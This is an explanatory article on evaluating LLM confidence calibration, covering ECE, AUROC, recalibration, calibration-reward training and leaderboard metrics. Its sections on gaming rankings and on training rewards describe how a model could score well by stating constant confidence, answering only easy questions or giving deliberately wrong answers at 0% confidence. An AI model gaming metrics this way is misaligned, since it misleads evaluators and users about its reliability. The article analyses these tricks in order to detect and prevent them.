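A model can be well calibrated even if it answers few questions correctly. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a model that was trained only on mathematics problems to state its confidence. It got very few SimpleQA questions right, but its calibration on them rivalled that of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-4, which were leading models at the time.

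A well-calibrated model may still be unable to tell which of its answers are wrong. Tao and colleagues found that the correlation between ECE and AUROC across their 80 models was generally low, and close to zero when they measured confidence from hedging language. A high ranking by ECE is therefore little evidence that a model's confidence will help users find its mistakes.

Even a better AUROC doesn't always mean better awareness of errors. Cacioli took the questions that an older model had got wrong with at least 70% confidence and checked how its successor did on them:

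| Change of model | AUROC | Old errors corrected | Change in confidence on the remaining errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B to Gemma 4 31B | 0.565 to 0.771 | 83% of 321 | −2.7 points (not significant) |
| Claude Opus 4.1 to 4.5 | 0.708 to 0.798 | 35% of 80 | −7.9 points |

Gemma improved mainly because it stopped making most of its earlier confident mistakes. It remained about as confident in the mistakes it still made. On the questions that the newer version got wrong and the older one didn't, the newer version's mean confidence was 91%. Claude became less confident in its remaining mistakes, which is what a user would want from better self-assessment.

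A model's confidence may also reflect how hard a question looks in general, not what that particular model can do. Moran and Whiting looked at questions on which one model said it would succeed and another said it would fail. After they allowed for differences in overall accuracy, the model that predicted success was no more likely to do better than the other. Mathematics seemed to be an exception, but only because reasoning models tried to solve the problems when asked how confident they were. The study used yes-or-no judgements, mostly about problems the model hadn't yet attempted, so the result may not apply to probabilities that a model states after answering.

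### Belief and honesty

People may think a well-calibrated model reports what it really believes. Some evidence supports this view. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* found signs that a model assesses its finished answer. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a model to reason about its uncertainty before stating a confidence. When the model repeated this reasoning for the same answer, its stated confidence usually changed little, as it should if the model has a stable estimate.

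Other evidence suggests that stated confidence isn't a coherent belief. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) asked for confidence in each of four options, only one of which could be right, so consistent answers would total no more than 100%. The average totals ranged from roughly 198% to 315% when the prompt presented the answer as the model's own, and from 135% to 243% when it presented the answer as the user's.

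Stated confidence also changes with the role a model plays. In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (2025), models stated higher confidence when playing experts and lower confidence when playing novices, with no notable change in performance. The weak link between stated and token confidence is less informative, because Zhang and colleagues caution that token confidence isn't a true measure of a model's uncertainty either.

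Stated confidence seems to contain some information from an internal assessment, but the prompt and the model's training also affect it. A calibration ranking can't show whether a model's stated confidence matches its internal assessment, because it compares stated confidence only with outcomes. Suppose a model's internal estimate is 90% on questions where it is right 70% of the time. If it states 90%, it is honest but overconfident. If training has taught it to state 70% without changing the internal estimate, it is well calibrated but doesn't report what it estimates.

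### Recalibration

A user with a log of past answers can often correct a model's confidence without changing the model. One common method, isotonic regression, finds the corrected values that best fit past outcomes, on the condition that they never fall as stated confidence rises. With a few confidence levels, this means replacing each level with the share of answers that were right, and merging neighbouring levels that are in the wrong order. Here is an invented log:

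| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Corrected confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 100 | 40 | 40% |
| 80% | 100 | 55 | 52.5% |
| 90% | 100 | 50 | 52.5% |
| 99% | 100 | 75 | 75% |

The model succeeded slightly less often when it stated 90% confidence than when it stated 80%, so the method merges those levels. If the success rates stay the same, the correction reduces ECE from 0.30 to about zero. AUROC rises only slightly, from 0.626 to 0.633, and only because of the merger.

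Wu and colleagues applied isotonic regression to five models on SimpleQA, using separate questions to fit the correction:

| Model | ECE before | Place | ECE after | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-3 Mini | 60.7% | 1 | 1.7% | 2 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 64.2% | 2 | 6.0% | 5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 68.1% | 3 | 1.5% | 1 |
| Phi-4 | 84.1% | 4 | 1.8% | 3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 88.6% | 5 | 3.6% | 4 |

Before the correction, Phi-4 was 23 points behind Grok-3 Mini. Afterwards, the two were nearly tied, and GPT-oss-120B had dropped from second place to last. A fairly small set of past answers was enough for most of the improvement. But BAS rose only to about zero for the other four, as with Llama in "Scoring the log".

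Recalibration can therefore easily fix a low ranking on ECE, but it usually can't fix a low AUROC. A ranking should show scores before and after recalibration because they apply to different users. Someone reading a probability in a chat window sees the raw number, while a company with thousands of graded answers can use the corrected one. For a fair comparison, the evaluator should fit every model's correction with the same method, on the same set of questions kept separate from the test, and report the Brier score and AUROC as well as ECE.

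### When a correction fails to carry over

A correction can make calibration worse if it is applied to questions that differ from those used to fit it. Suppose a model is right on 70% of the legal questions it answers with 90% confidence, so the correction lowers 90% to 70%. On programming questions, the model is right 92% of the time at 90% confidence. Applying the legal correction to these questions would increase the error from 2 points to 22.

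Imam ran into this problem when rescaling each Zuse model's raw scores with a single temperature, a number that divides the scores before they become probabilities. A temperature above 1 lowers confidence. For the largest model, rescaling reduced the calibration error on only 7 of 11 sources. The best temperature for each source ranged from about 0.25 to 2.5. A confidence cut-off chosen to allow 5% errors on one set of questions allowed 8.9% on another.

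A cut-off set on one benchmark can be too loose or too strict on another, depending on which is harder. *SCOPE* (2026) sets a cut-off for accepting the verdicts of models that judge other models' answers. With a target of at most 10% errors, cut-offs from an easier benchmark allowed up to 20% on harder ones. Cut-offs from harder benchmarks were too cautious on the easier one, with errors of 3.5% to 6.7%. Cut-offs transferred well between benchmarks of similar difficulty.

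Corrections sometimes carry over to other sets of questions. In *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026), a correction trained on one set and tested on another reduced ECE by about 14 points on average, though the gains were smaller when either set was PopQA, which has many questions about obscure subjects.

It is also hard to predict which correction method will work best on new data. *MVC-Bench* (2026) ranked methods for medical models that interpret images, then ranked them again on outside data. Over 30 tests, the average rank correlation was −0.06, so a method's rank on the original data did not predict its rank on the outside data. The safest course is to fit the correction on recent answers from the same model version, prompt and kind of question, and to check it again whenever any of these changes.

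### Ways to game a ranking

A developer can get a good ECE by having a model state its usual accuracy as its confidence every time, as model A did in "Scoring the log", but an AUROC of 0.5 reveals this. Copying market prices can similarly improve a model's ECE on forecasting tests, except that the prices do distinguish likely events from unlikely ones.

Answering only easy questions also works, unless the evaluator has fixed the list of questions and the rule for refusals.

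A model that deliberately answered every question wrong, with 0% confidence each time, would be useless, but its ECE and Brier score would both be zero, the best possible. Reporting accuracy beside these scores would show that every answer was wrong.

Other tricks may work only with one way of asking for confidence. *MIRROR* (2026) measures models' behaviour through five independent channels to make such tricks harder. Private questions also help, because developers can't tune their models to them.

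### Training on calibration rewards

Developers can also train a model directly on a calibration score. Whether this counts as gaming depends on what the model learns. The choice of reward matters too, because some rewards favor deliberately wrong answers. Suppose the reward is the negative of the Brier score, −(c − y)², where c is the stated confidence and y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If an answer has probability p of being right and the model states c = p, it earns −p(1 − p) on average. An answer that is certain to be wrong, given with 0% confidence, earns 0, which is more than any uncertain answer earns on average.

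Damani and colleagues avoid this by adding a reward for being right:

reward = y − (c − y)²

The best confidence is still c = p, and the expected reward becomes

p − p(1 − p) = p²

The model's expected reward rises with p, its probability of being right, so it does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its true probability. The logarithmic score wouldn't work as well here, because a model with less than about a 65% chance of being right would get a higher expected reward by giving a deliberately wrong answer at 0% confidence.

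They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, after removing some of the passages needed to answer them. They also tested it on six sets of questions that were not part of its training:

| Version | HotpotQA: accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Other sets: accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
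| Reward for right answers and calibration | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

The model's ECE was low on HotpotQA, which closely resembles its training data. ECE was seven times as high on the other sets, so testing only on questions like those in training would have greatly exaggerated the model's calibration. Part of the improvement was still real, because AUROC on the other sets rose from 0.54 to 0.68, and lowering every confidence by a fixed rule wouldn't have done that.

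*Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) also reports partial transfer. Training improved calibration and discrimination in new domains, but learning to state confidence on single questions didn't help models compare their confidence between two questions, or the reverse, unless the training covered both tasks.

Yax and Palminteri (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, trained ten open models to predict whether they would answer factual questions correctly. On questions close to the training data, the predictions tracked the models' accuracy. In other domains, they tracked how often the model would give the same answer. This suggests that in those domains, a model trained this way would still be confident in a mistake it makes every time.

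An evaluator can tell real improvement from fitting the test by comparing the trained model with its untrained version after ordinary recalibration, using new subjects and new ways of asking for confidence. If the trained model has a better AUROC and Brier score in this comparison, it has learned something useful about its own answers. If its only advantage is a lower ECE on questions like those in its training, a simple correction might have worked as well.

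### The "hallucination rate"

Some rankings that seem to measure calibration measure something else. One example is the "hallucination rate" in *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a leaderboard from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had a rate of 4% in October 2026. In November, the firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* reported a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort.

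Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, who introduced the test, describe it as measuring "knowledge calibration". Its prompt tells models to answer only if they are confident, but it doesn't ask for a probability. The rate is

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partly right answers + questions not attempted)

It shows how often a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't have the right one. GPT-6.2 Astra's 59% therefore doesn't mean that 59% of its answers were wrong, or that its stated probabilities were too high. An invented example with 100 questions shows how the two rankings can disagree:

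| | Right | Wrong | Not attempted | Hallucination rate | Share of attempted answers right | Stated confidence | Signed gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 | 12 | 8 | 60% | 87% | 87% | 0 |
| Model B | 30 | 3 | 67 | 4% | 91% | 99% | +8 points |

Model A's stated confidence is accurate, although it guesses far more often than Model B when it doesn't know the answer. Model B rarely guesses but is overconfident when it does answer.

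A model doesn't need much knowledge to get a low rate, since one that declined every question would score 0%. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate on the leaderboard, at 8%. Another very small model, MiniCPM5-1B, came first with 1% on an earlier version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*. The rate is still useful for choosing a model that declines questions it can't answer correctly.

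Figures that other organisations publish under the same name are comparable only if the definitions match. Published figures can also change. According to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026), OpenAI first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2% in its launch post for GPT-6 Astra, then changed it to 2% the same afternoon.

### Wording for a published ranking

A published ranking should state its main claim narrowly and put the results that complicate it in the same place. An evaluator could adapt this example, in which all the figures are invented:

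On 1,200 questions, divided equally between law, medicine and programming, Model A's stated probabilities were closer to its success rates than Model B's. Averaged over the three subjects and three prompts, ECE was 0.06 for A and 0.11 for B (95% interval for the difference: 0.02 to 0.08). A was better calibrated in law and medicine, but the programming result was inconclusive. After recalibration on 600 separate questions, both models had an ECE of 0.03. B then had the better Brier score (0.16 against 0.18) because its confidence better separated right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.81 against 0.73). Accuracy was 72% for A and 74% for B, and neither model refused any questions. The test used the October 2026 versions of both models, at high reasoning effort and without tools. It does not show which model is better calibrated on other subjects or with other prompts, which knows more, or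 which is more honest. The question-level results, prompts and grading rules are available to download.
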